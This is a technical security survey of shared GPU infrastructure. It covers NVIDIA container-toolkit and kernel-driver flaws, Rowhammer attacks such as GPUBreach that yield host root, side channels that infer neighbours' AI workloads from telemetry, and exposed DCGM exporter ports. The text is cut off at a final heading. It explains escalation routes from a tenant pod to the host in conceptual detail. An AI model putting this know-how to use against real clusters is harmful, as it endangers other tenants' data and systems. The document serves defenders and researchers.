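Wiz researchers Ben Sasson and Riancho (2025) showed container escapes at Replicate and DigitalOcean, two companies that run customers' AI workloads, in *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference. The researchers reported the problems and worked with both companies to fix them. Wiz says that at some providers, CVE-2024-0132 was enough to take over a whole Kubernetes cluster shared by several customers.

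These tests show that the exploits can work outside a contrived set-up, because at least some commercial services had no second barrier that stopped the attack. But Wiz's researchers are skilled and had permission or reported what they found, so their success doesn't show that criminals have used the same flaws.

Public records contain little sign that attackers have used these flaws. For CVE-2025-23359, CISA lists a proof of concept but no attacks. GCVE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025) shows CISA's entry for NVIDIAScape as "none", and OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) shows the same for the 2026 flaw. OffSeq, a vulnerability-tracking site, had found no reports of attacks using the 2026 flaw by mid-November 2026, and its sensors had recorded no attack traffic.

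This is weak evidence that no attacks have happened. CISA entered "none" for NVIDIAScape on 18 July 2025, but attackers already had access to a working exploit that Wiz had published the day before. Sensors that watch internet traffic would probably miss an attack that begins when a tenant starts a container inside a private cluster. An intruder with root on the node could also delete the local logs.

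To exploit NVIDIAScape, criminals would need instructions, which have been public since July 2025; a GPU container, which anyone can rent; and a provider running a vulnerable version of the toolkit, as some still were in 2026.

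## Flaws in the GPU kernel driver

Updating the Container Toolkit fixes the known vulnerabilities in how containers are created, but programs in a running GPU container still send requests to NVIDIA's kernel driver. The driver container loads this driver into the kernel that all containers on the node share, so a flaw in the driver can give a tenant root on the host. The tenant doesn't need a crafted image or special settings in the pod's manifest to exploit it.

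Taking privileges away from the tenant's pod doesn't close this route, because a program that can't reach the driver can't use the GPU.

### The path of a request

When a program asks for some GPU memory, for example, the request passes through four layers:

1. The program calls NVIDIA's CUDA library, which runs inside the container with the program's own rights.
2. The library opens a device file such as `/dev/nvidiactl` and makes an `ioctl` call, a general-purpose system call that hands a command and a block of data to a device's driver.
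3. NVIDIA's kernel modules carry out the command. The main one is `nvidia.ko`, and `nvidia-uvm.ko` manages memory that the CPU and GPU share. Both run with the kernel's full rights.
4. For some tasks, the driver exchanges messages with the GPU System Processor, a small processor on the card that runs NVIDIA's firmware.

An attacker can bypass the CUDA library, so it does not protect the driver. According to the security company Quarkslab, most of the driver's `ioctl` commands are open to unprivileged users. NVIDIA intends them for its own libraries, but anyone can call them directly using header files that NVIDIA publishes. The driver therefore has to check every size, address and identifier it receives as if an attacker had chosen it.

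A missed check in the driver is more serious than one in an ordinary program because the driver can write to the memory where the kernel records each process's user, capabilities and namespaces. An attacker who can make the driver write to the wrong place can change the record for their own process and become root on the host, outside the container. User namespaces wouldn't stop this, since the kernel stores them in the same memory.

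An OpenShift bug report about NVIDIA's GPU Operator 25.3.0 shows these interfaces exposed in an ordinary pod. A company's penetration testers opened a shell in a container that was running a Python program on an L4 GPU. The container had the device file for only one card, `/dev/nvidia2`, but it also had `/dev/nvidiactl`, `/dev/nvidia-uvm`, `/dev/nvidia-uvm-tools` and `/dev/nvidia-modeset`. Any user in the container could read and write all five files. Kubernetes had limited the tenant to one card without limiting which parts of the driver it could call.

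The testers were more worried about a socket, `/run/nvidia-persistenced/socket`, which was also open to every user. It belongs to the persistence daemon, a host service that keeps the driver initialised while no program is using the GPU. The administrators hadn't mounted the socket, so the Container Toolkit probably added it. The testers rated the finding high, though they confirmed only that the socket was there and didn't show that they could make the daemon do anything harmful. The bug report is marked unresolved. A flaw in the daemon could give an attacker another way onto the host through the socket, but the device files look like the larger risk, and a GPU pod needs them.

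### A root shell through two small bugs

Quarkslab found two flaws in the driver by testing its memory functions by hand, and published a working exploit on 14 October 2025. The first, CVE-2025-23300, is in `nvidia-uvm.ko`. A certain request makes the driver look up the GPU for memory that belongs to no GPU, which crashes the kernel thread handling the request. A flaw like this normally lets an attacker disrupt the machine and do little else.

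The crash also exposes the second flaw, CVE-2025-23280, which is a use-after-free. `nvidia.ko` keeps a pointer to the crashed thread's memory and uses it after the kernel frees that memory. An attacker who puts their own data in the freed memory can influence what the driver does next.

Quarkslab's test machine was a ThinkPad laptop with an NVIDIA T550 GPU, running Ubuntu 24.04 and version 570.86.15 of the open-source driver modules. From an unprivileged process, Quarkslab gained read and write access to kernel memory and opened a root shell.

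The exploit probably wouldn't work unchanged on a busy GPU node. Quarkslab expects it to fail on systems under constant heavy load, because other activity upsets its timing. It also relied on the laptop's webcam driver, which a GPU container normally couldn't access. It left most of the NVIDIA driver unusable, so tenants starting new GPU work would soon have noticed. The flaws are still a risk on a server, because a GPU container can send the same requests to the driver, and another researcher might find a way to exploit them without a webcam.

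Quarkslab reported the flaws on 18 June 2025, and NVIDIA released fixes 113 days later, on 9 October. In July NVIDIA had replied that it couldn't reproduce the flaws. In August it proposed to fix them by mid-January 2026 and asked Quarkslab to wait. Quarkslab refused but extended its own deadline by 30 days. The fixes may be incomplete, because NVIDIA wrote a safer replacement for the function behind the use-after-free but, as far as Quarkslab could see, used it in only one place. Quarkslab hasn't tested whether the driver is still vulnerable elsewhere.

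The node in the OpenShift bug report was running driver 570.124.06 in July 2025. That release came after the one Quarkslab exploited and before the fix, so it almost certainly had both flaws.

### The bulletins of 2026

NVIDIA discloses driver flaws in batches. TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack* counts 14 in the May 2026 bulletin, and Cybersecurity Help's *SB2026051922* (2026) counts 15. The most serious is CVE-2026-24187, another use-after-free in the Linux driver, with a CVSS score of 8.8. NVIDIA's description, reproduced in MITRE's *CVE-2026-24187*, lists code execution and privilege escalation among the possible results but doesn't identify the vulnerable part of the driver.

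According to CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-24187* (2026), an attack isn't complex and requires low privileges and local access, meaning that the attacker can already run code on the machine. The need for local access is an obstacle on someone's own workstation, but every tenant on a shared GPU node already has it.

At least five of the May flaws affect Linux. The records for at least two explicitly cover Tesla, the name NVIDIA's bulletins use for data-centre GPUs. AhnLab's *NVIDIA Product Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-24187)* lists Tesla drivers for the most serious flaw, and GCVE lists them for CVE-2026-24199. A record at CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, gives 595.71.05, 580.159.03 and 535.309.01 as the first safe versions on their respective driver branches.

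OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computing power for research, rated the May update high and notified its security contacts. NVIDIA had also patched two programs for serving AI models, but OSG considered the Linux driver flaws the most relevant to its members.

The next large bulletin, on 30 September, was several times longer. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026) reports 98 CVEs in the display driver, which is NVIDIA's name for the GPU driver even on servers without a display. NVIDIA rated 63 of them high and 35 medium. The flaws include out-of-bounds reads and writes, use-after-free errors and faulty access checks, in the kernel modules and firmware among other places. Security NEXT gives one total for Windows and Linux, so the number affecting Linux data-centre drivers is at most 98 and probably lower.

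NVIDIA disclosed another 16 flaws in its vGPU software at the same time. According to HardverFokusz.hu's *Kritikus Nvidia-frissítés érkezett régebbi GPU-khoz* (2026), the worst is CVE-2026-47574 in the Linux vGPU manager, with a score of 9.9. It matters to clusters that use virtual machines to keep tenants apart.

One of the fixed Linux drivers, 615.71.09, had been available for three weeks. UbuntuHandbook's *NVIDIA 615.71.09 Released with Better Windows Gaming on Linux* (2026) dates its release to 9 September. NVIDIA publishes the source code of its open modules, so a skilled attacker could have compared the new version with the old one to look for the fixes before most administrators knew the flaws existed.

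Another bulletin followed on 7 December. Schock (2026), in *NVIDIA-Linux-Treiber*, describes the one flaw it lists, CVE-2026-65152, as a faulty permission check in the Linux kernel driver. Someone without administrator rights who can use the GPU's device files can change memory that the driver shares with the host and that should be read-only. An ordinary GPU pod meets both conditions. NVIDIA credits the discovery to Eric Daniels of Modal, a company that rents out GPU computing. For the Tesla drivers covered by the bulletin, the first safe versions are now 580.196.11 and 595.112.13, so a node last updated in May is vulnerable again. Schock also mentions NvRoot and ForgePtr, two open-module flaws that researchers published in November.

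The table compares five of the flaws from 2025 and 2026.

| CVE | Type of flaw | CVSS | Driver | What an attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-23280 | Use-after-free | 7.0 | Linux | Local access, low privileges; a complex attack |
| CVE-2026-24187 | Use-after-free | 8.8 | Linux, including data-centre | Local access, low privileges |
| CVE-2026-24190 | Improper access to GPU resources | 7.8 | Windows and Linux | Local access, low privileges |
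| CVE-2026-24193 | Write outside the intended memory | 7.8 | Windows and Linux | Local access, low privileges |
| CVE-2026-65152 | Faulty permission check | 8.8 | Linux, including data-centre | Local access to the GPU device files |

### Why the counts say little about risk

The number of flaws rose from 14 or 15 in May to 98 in September, but people may have searched harder, or NVIDIA may have saved up fixes for one release, so the increase doesn't establish a proportional rise in danger. A long list of fixed flaws can even be good news for those who install the update. An attacker needs only one flaw that works on the target node, and it may be one that nobody has reported.

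The May bulletin's total also counts every flaw equally, though some are much more useful to a malicious tenant than others. NVD's *CVE-2026-24198 Detail* says an "advanced attacker" could use that flaw to leak a limited amount of memory. Cybersecurity Help adds that the attacker must already be privileged, which would rule out most tenants. By contrast, anyone with an ordinary account can exploit CVE-2026-24187.

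Severity scores are a better guide, but not a very good one. Rapid7's *CVE-2025-23280* (2025) lists a score of 7.0 for the flaw Quarkslab used to get a root shell, the lowest of the five in the table. The score is lower partly because the attack is complex, but that complexity protects a node much less once somebody has published a working exploit.

Assessors also disagree about how severe the same flaw is. NVIDIA gives CVE-2026-24187 a score of 8.8. ZeroPath reports that the security company Tenable gives it 7.8, and attributes the difference mainly to "scope", which is whether an attack reaches beyond the vulnerable component's security boundary. Cybersecurity Help rates every flaw in the bulletin low. NVIDIA's score seems the most appropriate for a shared node, because an attacker who controls the kernel has escaped their own container and can reach everyone else's.

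### Reaching the driver through the card's memory

Quarkslab attacked the driver with requests from user space. Researchers at the University of Toronto attacked it by corrupting the GPU's memory and then sending the driver false data from the card.

They used Rowhammer, a weakness in memory chips. Repeatedly reading one row of memory cells can flip bits in neighbouring rows from 0 to 1 or back. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to do this on a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA A6000. They caused eight bit flips and used such flips to damage AI models stored on the card, in some cases lowering accuracy by 80%, but they didn't gain any privileges.

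Three attacks published in 2026 targeted the GPU's page tables, which determine what memory each program can use. NVIDIA cards keep these tables in the same memory as users' data. If an attacker's program can alter its own page table, it can read and change everything in the card's memory, including other tenants' data.

In two of the three attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, the card then read and wrote the host's memory directly. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) reports that GeForge ended with a root shell on a machine with an RTX 3060. Both attacks required the IOMMU, the hardware that limits which parts of the host's memory a device can access, to be off. Vendors recommend turning it on.

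The third attack works even with the IOMMU on, because it exploits the driver. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) again used an A6000. The IOMMU still let the card write to the host memory buffers it uses to exchange messages with the driver. Normally only the card's firmware and memory-management hardware write there, so the driver used some of the values without checking them. A false value made the driver write past the end of a buffer in kernel memory, which allowed the attacker's ordinary process to gain root privileges. Gururaj Saileshwar, one of the researchers, said the last stage works "by exploiting memory-safety bugs in the NVIDIA driver" (The Hacker News, 2026).

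The researchers read through the driver and found dozens of places where it used data from the card without checking it. NVIDIA had written checks for some of these places, but they were active only in debug versions, not in the driver that customers install.

On a shared GPU, an attacker could do harm without reaching the host. In the same study, a program that took turns on the GPU with a victim's program recovered the victim's secret encryption key in 44 of 1,000 attempts. It could also copy a language model's weights. Changing a single instruction in NVIDIA's mathematics library while it was in GPU memory cut the accuracy of five image-recognition models from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1%.

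NVIDIA recommends error-correcting memory (ECC) as the main defence against Rowhammer, and GPUBreach worked only with ECC off. The researchers found two cloud providers that left it off by default on A6000 and A4000 cards. ECC takes up about 6% of a card's memory and can slow the card by up to 10%.

*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) showed that ECC isn't enough to prevent these attacks. The researchers hammered the target rows much harder and got between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four types of card with ECC off, compared with 16 in GPUHammer. At that rate, several bits sometimes flip close together, which ECC can't correct. With ECC on, the researchers still achieved privilege escalation on an A6000.

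| Attack | Card | IOMMU | ECC | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | A6000 | Not relevant | Off | Damaged AI models |
| GDDRHammer | A6000 | Off | Off | Access to host memory |
| GeForge | RTX 3060 | Off | Off | Root shell on the host |
| GPUBreach | A6000 | On | Off | Root shell on the host, through the driver |
| GPUThor | A6000 | On | On | Privilege escalation |

A failed attempt can also disrupt other tenants. In the GPUThor tests with ECC on, the A6000 hit an uncorrectable error about once an hour, and each error stopped every program on the card until someone reset the card or rebooted the machine. After enough of these errors, the card reports itself as defective.

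All five studies used cards with GDDR6 memory, which is common in workstations and cheaper cloud servers. The A100 and H100 use HBM, and nobody had shown a Rowhammer attack on it when GPUBreach came out. GPUBreach also leaves open whether its method works on a card divided with MIG. These limits apply to the bit flips, not to the driver's missing checks. GPUBreach tested the driver stage on versions from 545.23.08 to 580.95.05. The stage worked with simulated flips on an L4, a data-centre card on which GPUBreach couldn't cause real ones. An attacker who found another way to control what the card writes could use the same driver weakness to reach the host.

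The team reported GPUBreach to NVIDIA in November 2025, and NVIDIA replied that it might update its notice on Rowhammer. Making the driver check everything it receives from the GPU would be more useful. It wouldn't protect tenants' data on the GPU, but it would block this way of becoming root on the host.

### Why patches reach nodes late

The GPU kernel driver is harder to update than most programs on a node because Linux won't unload a kernel module while any program is using it. Every GPU job on the node has to stop first, whichever tenant owns it, along with monitoring agents such as DCGM Exporter.

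A GPU Operator driver update begins when an administrator sets a new driver version in the ClusterPolicy or installs an operator release that includes one. The upgrade controller then cordons, empties, updates and uncordons each node in turn, recording its progress in the node label `nvidia.com/gpu-driver-upgrade-state`. If configured to, it waits for selected jobs to finish before deleting the pods that use GPUs. If the deletion fails and the administrator has allowed a full drain, it also evicts the node's other pods.

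A training job that the controller stops loses all its work since it last saved its progress, so administrators prefer to wait for jobs to finish. By default, the controller upgrades one node at a time. If a cluster had 100 GPU nodes and the controller waited a day for jobs on each, the update would take 100 days. The September and December bulletins were only 68 days apart, so the cluster would need another update before it had finished the first. Upgrading more nodes in parallel is faster but takes more GPUs out of service at once.

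The in-place restart that NVIDIA added in version 26.7.0 avoids interrupting GPU jobs only when the driver's configuration stays the same, for example when the pod crashes or an operator upgrade doesn't change the driver. A security fix comes as a new driver version, which changes the configuration, so the node still has to go through the full procedure.

In-place restarts can also mislead someone checking whether a node is up to date, because a driver pod that started five minutes ago may be using kernel modules that were loaded months earlier. The file `/proc/driver/nvidia/version` gives the version currently loaded.

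The same confusion can arise when administrators install the driver on the host themselves. The package manager can put a fixed driver on the disk while the vulnerable one stays in memory. Schock notes that the update takes effect only after a reboot or module reload. Until then, a scanner that checks only installed packages would report the node as safe.

In the NVIDIA forum thread *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*, an administrator of GPU servers on a financial company's closed network asked whether the May update was mandatory there, given that the flaw requires local access. If only a few trusted people run programs on those servers, waiting for a maintenance window may be reasonable. On a node that runs tenants' code, isolating the network from the internet gives little protection against this flaw, because the attacker may already have a pod there.

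## Experiments that infer workloads from GPU telemetry

Researchers have measured how often a tenant that can see only GPU telemetry correctly guesses what its neighbours are running. Such a tenant has to guess because, unlike an attacker who becomes root through the GPU driver, it can't read other tenants' data directly.

Most of these experiments run known programs, record the GPU's readings and train a classifier, a program that learns to match recordings to labels. They then test the classifier on recordings it has not seen. Its score has to be compared with the score from guessing, because 90% is much more impressive with 40 possible answers than with two. Some studies report an F1 score instead of accuracy. F1 combines the share of the classifier's identifications that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. A perfect F1 score is 100%.

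These tests usually make the attacker's job easier than it would be in practice, because the victim runs one of the programs the classifier was trained on, while a real tenant may be running something else.

### Performance counters and memory readings

GPUs have built-in performance counters that record events such as instructions executed and bytes moved. Developers read them through NVIDIA's profiling interface, CUPTI, to find out why a program is slow. In 2018, *Rendered Insecure*, by Naghibijouybari and colleagues, showed that an ordinary program could use these counters and GPU memory readings to spy on other programs. According to a comparison of similar attacks in *Veiled Pathways*, by Miao, Zhang and colleagues, the spy program sampled memory use 16,000 times a second and identified which of 200 websites a person was visiting with 90.04% accuracy (random guessing would achieve 0.5%).

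In February 2019, NVIDIA released a driver update that can restrict the counters to administrators. The restriction was the default by 2026, according to *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026).

The restriction did not cover memory readings. Miao's team repeated the memory attack on 40 websites without root access, using a driver released after the restriction, and reached 93.0% accuracy, compared with 2.5% for guessing.

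The restriction is probably also why DCGM Exporter needs the `SYS_ADMIN` capability for its profiling metrics. If an administrator grants that capability and leaves port 9400 open, any tenant can read averages from hardware counters that NVIDIA has closed to ordinary users. Those averages change far more slowly than the readings an attacker could once take directly.

### NVBleed: watching traffic between GPUs

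Even with access to the counters, a spy can't simply profile its neighbour. Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues (2025) note in *ShadowScope* that CUPTI can profile only the work done in the profiler's own context (one program's session on the GPU). Some counters for the NVLink connections between GPUs are an exception.

*NVBleed* (Zhang, Marquez and colleagues, 2025) examined 14 NVLink counters. Those with "user" in their names counted only transfers by the program reading them, but those with "total" covered all traffic on the link. By watching the totals for data sent and received, a spy could see when another program moved data, how much and in which direction.

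The paper also describes an attack that doesn't use counters. A program repeatedly copied 256 bytes across a link and timed each copy, which took longer when another program was using the link. Even a 4-byte transfer by the other program added more than 10% to the copy time.

The researchers tested both methods on a DGX-1 server with eight P100 GPUs and a Google Cloud machine with eight V100s. The victim ran one of 18 applications: eight molecular dynamics benchmarks and ten neural networks in training. They recorded each application 50 times and kept a fifth of the recordings for testing. Random guessing would have been right 5.6% of the time. The table gives the best F1 score for each set-up.

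| GPUs used by the victim | DGX-1, delays only | DGX-1, delays and counters | Google Cloud, delays only | Google Cloud, delays and counters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82.7% | 92.2% | 96.8% | 97.8% |
| 4 | 88.0% | 95.4% | 89.2% | 88.6% |
| 8 | 82.3% | 90.9% | 73.4% | 85.4% |

Each score is based on about 180 test recordings, so one percentage point is only about two recordings. The counters clearly helped on the DGX-1, but on Google Cloud they made a real difference only when the victim used all eight GPUs.

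In a second test, the victim used the 3D program Blender to render one of 50 cartoon characters, always in the same scene. On a Google Cloud machine with two V100s, the spy identified the character with an F1 score of 91.6%, or 86.9% using delays alone. Guessing would score 2%. The traffic therefore revealed something about the victim's data as well as which program was running.

It is less clear that an ordinary tenant on a Kubernetes node could do this. Zhang and colleagues describe the NVLink counters as accessible to users, but acknowledge that the method fails where the 2019 restriction is in force unless the attacker can install an older driver, which a tenant's pod can't do. Both test machines ran drivers from 2023, so the researchers could probably read the counters because they administered the machines.

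Timing the link needs no special privileges, but the spy kept data on the GPUs at both ends. A pod normally gets only the GPUs Kubernetes assigns it, so the spy would probably have to share a GPU with the victim, for example through time-slicing.

### The leak between virtual machines

NVBleed also demonstrated a leak between two virtual machines that shared no GPU. The researchers rented a Google Cloud machine with four V100s and created two virtual machines inside it, each with two of the GPUs. The victim rendered characters on its pair. The spy read the counters on one of its own GPUs, which had an NVLink connection to the victim's pair that neither side was using. Those counters still rose and fell with the victim's traffic, and the spy used them to identify the character with an F1 score of 88.6%, again compared with 2% for guessing.

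Restricting counters to administrators does not help here, because a customer who rents a virtual machine is normally its administrator. However, Zhang and colleagues created both virtual machines themselves. They did not show that Google gives linked GPUs to different customers, and they assumed that the attacker was already on the victim's server.

Neither NVIDIA nor Google appears to have announced a change to these counters in response. NVIDIA seems to think the situation shouldn't arise. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) reports that the company told another team in 2026 that NVLink is not shared across untrusted tenants. If cloud providers follow that rule, the attack between virtual machines won't work on their servers. But a Kubernetes administrator can break the rule without noticing by letting the scheduler place two tenants' pods on one server with linked GPUs.

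### Utilisation readings that any user can get

NVIDIA's management library, NVML, supplies the figures that `nvidia-smi` displays, and much of it works without root. Miao and colleagues used it to measure how busy the GPU's video decoder was. This depends on a video's resolution, frame rate and encoding, so websites that play videos automatically produce different patterns. The researchers recorded 15 visits to each of 40 websites on a Windows 11 computer, taking five readings a second for one minute per visit. Their classifier identified the correct site 89.17% of the time, and 98.3% with memory readings added.

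Web browsing is rare on GPU servers, but the team also monitored an A100 while it trained image-recognition models. The A100 has a separate engine for decoding JPEG images. Larger networks spend longer calculating between batches of images, so they keep this engine less busy. Its average utilization differed visibly between AlexNet, ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and ResNet-50, listed here in order of increasing depth. The engine was also busier when the victim was testing its model than when it was training it, which revealed how long each pass through the data took. The spy didn't have to run anything on the GPU. The demonstration covered only four networks and reported no accuracy, and the method works only if the victim uses the JPEG engine.

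Power readings can also leak information across MIG partitions. In *PolicySniff* (Fu, Shao and colleagues, 2026), a program in one instance on an A100 sent a signal by alternating between working and idling in half-second slots, and an ordinary user in another instance recovered every bit from the whole card's power draw.

### Classifying jobs from routine monitoring

The studies whose data most resemble the exporter's output were meant to help manage or regulate computing. *The MIT Supercloud Dataset* (2021) presents a public collection of monitoring logs from a working research cluster as material for finding wasted resources, predicting failures and detecting policy violations. In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) used 3,430 jobs from this dataset whose contents they knew, all of which were training neural networks on V100 GPUs.

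Classifiers had to identify which of 26 kinds of neural network a job used from one minute of readings, taken nine times a second. The readings covered GPU utilisation, memory utilisation, free memory, used memory, two temperatures and power draw. The best classifier was right 93.0% of the time on a minute from the middle of a job and about 91% on a random minute. On the first minute, no classifier did better than about 83%, probably because many jobs start the same way, by loading data. Always guessing the most common network would have been right for about 7% of jobs.

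The 93% may be somewhat too high. Many jobs used several GPUs, so the 3,430 jobs produced more than 17,000 recordings. The researchers set aside a fifth of the recordings for testing but don't mention keeping each job's recordings together. If they didn't keep them together, they may have trained the classifier on one GPU's recording and tested it on a nearly identical recording from the same job.

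DCGM Exporter's default fields include a counterpart to each of the seven sensors. When a pod has a GPU to itself, the metrics for that GPU describe one workload, as the MIT recordings do. An attacker with access to the metrics may also have the labels needed to train a classifier, because other tenants' pod names often describe their jobs. For example, readings from one tenant's `resnet50-train` pod can serve as a training example for identifying the workload in another tenant's `job-17` pod. The attacker can also run known programs in its own pod and collect their readings from the same exporter.

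Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, asked the simpler question of whether a GPU is training a model or doing something else. They wanted to help regulators check what data centres are doing. They took nine NVML readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, including the A100, H100, H200 and B200. The non-training workloads included language model inference, scientific simulations and cryptocurrency mining.

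Their classifier was right 98.2% of the time, compared with about 62% for always answering "training". It also did reasonably well on workloads it hadn't been trained on. In a test that used only undisguised workloads and left each one out of the training data in turn, its average accuracy on the missing workload was 97.6%.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the power draw of one H200 GPU with a probe around its cables. At 10 million readings a second, they distinguished training, inference (a trained model producing answers) and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. The test covered 17 language models and 25 other workloads, and always answering "training" would have scored about 55%. A tenant on a shared Kubernetes node couldn't use this method, because they can't attach a probe to the provider's server. The result suggests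 that very fast readings add little when the categories are this broad, since Rahman and Tajdari did about as well with one reading a second on a slightly easier task.

The table compares the main results. A dash means that the studies don't give the figure.

| What the classifier identified | Access | Hardware | Readings per second | Possible answers | Result | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
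| Websites, from memory use | Ordinary program | — | 16,000 | 200 | 90.0% accuracy | 0.5% |
| Websites, from the video decoder | Ordinary program | Desktop GPU | 5 | 40 | 89.2% accuracy | 2.5% |
| Applications, from NVLink | Counters and timing | P100 and V100 | — | 18 | F1 of 85% to 98% | 5.6% |
| Blender characters, across virtual machines | Counters, in the attacker's own virtual machine | V100 | — | 50 | F1 of 88.6% | 2% |
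| Neural networks, from cluster logs | Monitoring data | V100 | 9 | 26 | 93.0% accuracy | About 7% |
| Training or not | Monitoring data | Nine GPU models | 1 | 2 | 98.2% accuracy | About 62% |
| Training, inference or non-AI work | Physical probe | H200 | 10 million | 3 | 97% accuracy | About 55% |

### What slower readings leave out

All of these studies took readings more often than the exporter's default of once every 30 seconds. Prometheus can collect from the exporter every 15 seconds, but it then records each value twice. At the default setting, the exporter provides two readings per minute, compared with the 540 per sensor that Tang and colleagues collected in the same time.

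Readings taken every 30 seconds can't reliably show a pattern that repeats more than once a minute. If a hypothetical training job takes two seconds per step and pauses for three minutes every hour to save its progress, the individual steps can't be seen because 15 of them pass between readings. The pause shows up as about six low readings in a row. Start and stop times, memory use, average power and daily changes in load are also visible.

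NVBleed tests the effect of slower sampling. Cutting the counter readings to one a second lowered the F1 score for Blender characters from about 90% to somewhat above 40%, which is still 20 times better than guessing.

Rahman and Tajdari's results suggest that slow sampling is less of an obstacle to answering broad questions about a workload. Their classifier was right 98.15% of the time with five seconds of data, or about five readings. Five readings contain little rhythm, so the classifier probably relied largely on the levels of power, memory and utilisation, which the exporter publishes. At the exporter's default rate, an attacker would have five readings after two and a half minutes.

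The same study also provides evidence against relying on levels alone, because 101 of 286 set-ups that ran models without training them did as much calculation per byte of memory traffic as training does. Rahman and Tajdari concluded that a classifier needs data on how readings change over time. They leave other sampling rates to future work, and none of these studies measured accuracy at one reading every 30 seconds.

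With default exporter output, an attacker who watches for hours could probably tell training from serving much better than by guessing. They would be less likely to identify the exact network, though memory use would rule out many candidates. Recognising a website or a Blender character seems unrealistic, because a one-minute recording would contain only two readings.

If an administrator shortens the exporter's interval to one second, Rahman and Tajdari's result applies almost directly. The exporter can publish all nine of their readings, although the two for PCIe traffic require `SYS_ADMIN`. The NVLink result applies less well. The exporter publishes each GPU's NVLink traffic under the name of the pod that holds the GPU, so the attacker wouldn't need a counter on a shared link, but even reading the traffic once a second gave a much weaker result than reading it at full speed.

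A tenant on a time-sliced GPU doesn't have to wait for the exporter, because it can query NVML from its own container several times a second, as Miao's team did. Gargiulo and Kulp put NVML's update rate at tens of readings a second. But these readings mix the tenant's work with its neighbours'. Tang's and Rahman's classifiers were trained on recordings of one workload at a time, so they would probably be less accurate on mixed readings.

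### Learning about neighbours without any metrics

Hiding every metric would not end this kind of leakage, because programs that share hardware slow one another down. An attacker can time its own work to detect when another program is busy. Unlike someone reading an open metrics port, this attacker needs a GPU, or part of one, on the victim's server.

In *Behind Bars*, Gu, Levine and colleagues found that activity in one MIG instance on an H100 can delay programs in another. They first noticed the interference with NVIDIA's profiler, which usually requires privileged access, and then looked for an effect that an unprivileged program could measure. One type of memory read took longer whenever a program in another instance started a new function on the GPU. Language models start these functions in recognisable patterns, so the researchers could tell which model the other instance was running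 and estimate the length of its prompts and answers.

*PAGE404*, from October 2026, describes a similar leak on the GH200, a module that combines an NVIDIA CPU and GPU. When a GPU program keeps using data stored in the CPU's memory, the hardware counts the accesses and the driver eventually moves the data closer. MIG instances share the counters and the driver. An attacker can't read the counters, but it can observe when its own data moves, and a busy neighbour changes that timing. Nazaraliyev and colleagues distinguished ten GPU programs with 94% accuracy, against 10% for guessing, and language models with about 90%. They also estimated how many tokens (word fragments) a model had processed, with an average error of 4.6 tokens.

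NVIDIA replied that it didn't consider this a security issue. Besides its point about NVLink, it called the leaked information coarse. The researchers object that their attack doesn't require a shared NVLink connection, which seems right, since they carried it out between MIG instances of a single GPU.

Song and colleagues showed in November 2026 that an attacker can infer another tenant's workload even when the two use separate GPUs, if both GPUs reach the server's main memory through the same controller. The attacker repeatedly read its own data from that memory and timed each read. The reads slowed down while the victim's language model was generating an answer, and the length of the slowdown tracked the length of the answer with a rank correlation of 0.99. Where a model's refusals were shorter than its normal answers, the attacker could also detect refusals with a balanced accuracy of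 up to 95.5%, against 50% for guessing.

This attack works only if the victim's model sends data to main memory in a steady stream. On a production set-up using the serving programs vLLM and LMCache, the data came in bursts and the researchers found no usable signal. Even in favourable conditions, the complete attack failed on about a third of newly started victim processes.

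## Internet scans of exposed GPU monitoring services

In most of the experiments on inferring workloads, the attacker already had the readings. A real attacker must first find an exporter that responds to requests. In spring 2026, the security company Lava scanned the public internet and found more than 2,000 servers on which anyone could open DCGM Exporter's metrics page. About a quarter also exposed debugging pages that anyone could use to crash the exporter.

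### More than 12,000 GPUs on open ports

Lava ran four scans between March and May. Markovic reports that the servers found in these scans listed more than 12,000 different GPUs and belonged to nearly 300 organisations (*High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring*, 2026). Every server sent its metrics over unencrypted HTTP without requiring a password.

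Lava's scans don't show how many administrators protect their exporters with a password. A scanner recognises an exporter by the page it returns, and a password-protected exporter doesn't return that page, so Lava may have missed the protected ones. Administrators have had the option of a password since January 2024, when NVIDIA added encryption and passwords to the exporter.

The table gives breakdowns by country, from Markovic, and by type of operator, from *Lava flags NVIDIA DCGM flaw exposing AI GPU servers* (Lagonsin, 2026). Neoclouds are companies that mainly rent out GPUs. Shares marked "about" are calculated from the published figures.

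| Grouped by | Group | Share of exposed GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Country | United States | 44% (5,274 GPUs) |
| | Romania | About 17% (2,054) |
| | China | About 16% (1,967) |
| | Elsewhere | About 23% |
| Operator | Consumer GPU and mining farms | 35% |
| | Neoclouds | 25% |
| | Traditional hosting and colocation | 19% |
| | Others, including universities and telecoms companies | About 21% |

One large farm could account for much of a country's total, so national totals are weak evidence of how careful administrators are in each country.

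Lava valued the hardware at more than $100 million, or roughly $8,000 a card. An H100 costs several times that, so many of the cards must have been cheaper models such as the RTX 4090, which Lava also found. The total is a poor measure of the risk, because reading a card's temperature doesn't give someone control of it.

About 60% of the GPUs were idle when Lava scanned them. An idle GPU reveals little about a tenant's work, but a competitor could use the figure to estimate a provider's unused capacity. Lava could also track the load of individual GPUs across scans by their unique identifiers, even when a server's name or address had changed.

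Some of these pages probably identified hardware but not tenants, because the exporter omits pod names by default outside Kubernetes and a mining farm may have no tenants.

### Who opened the ports

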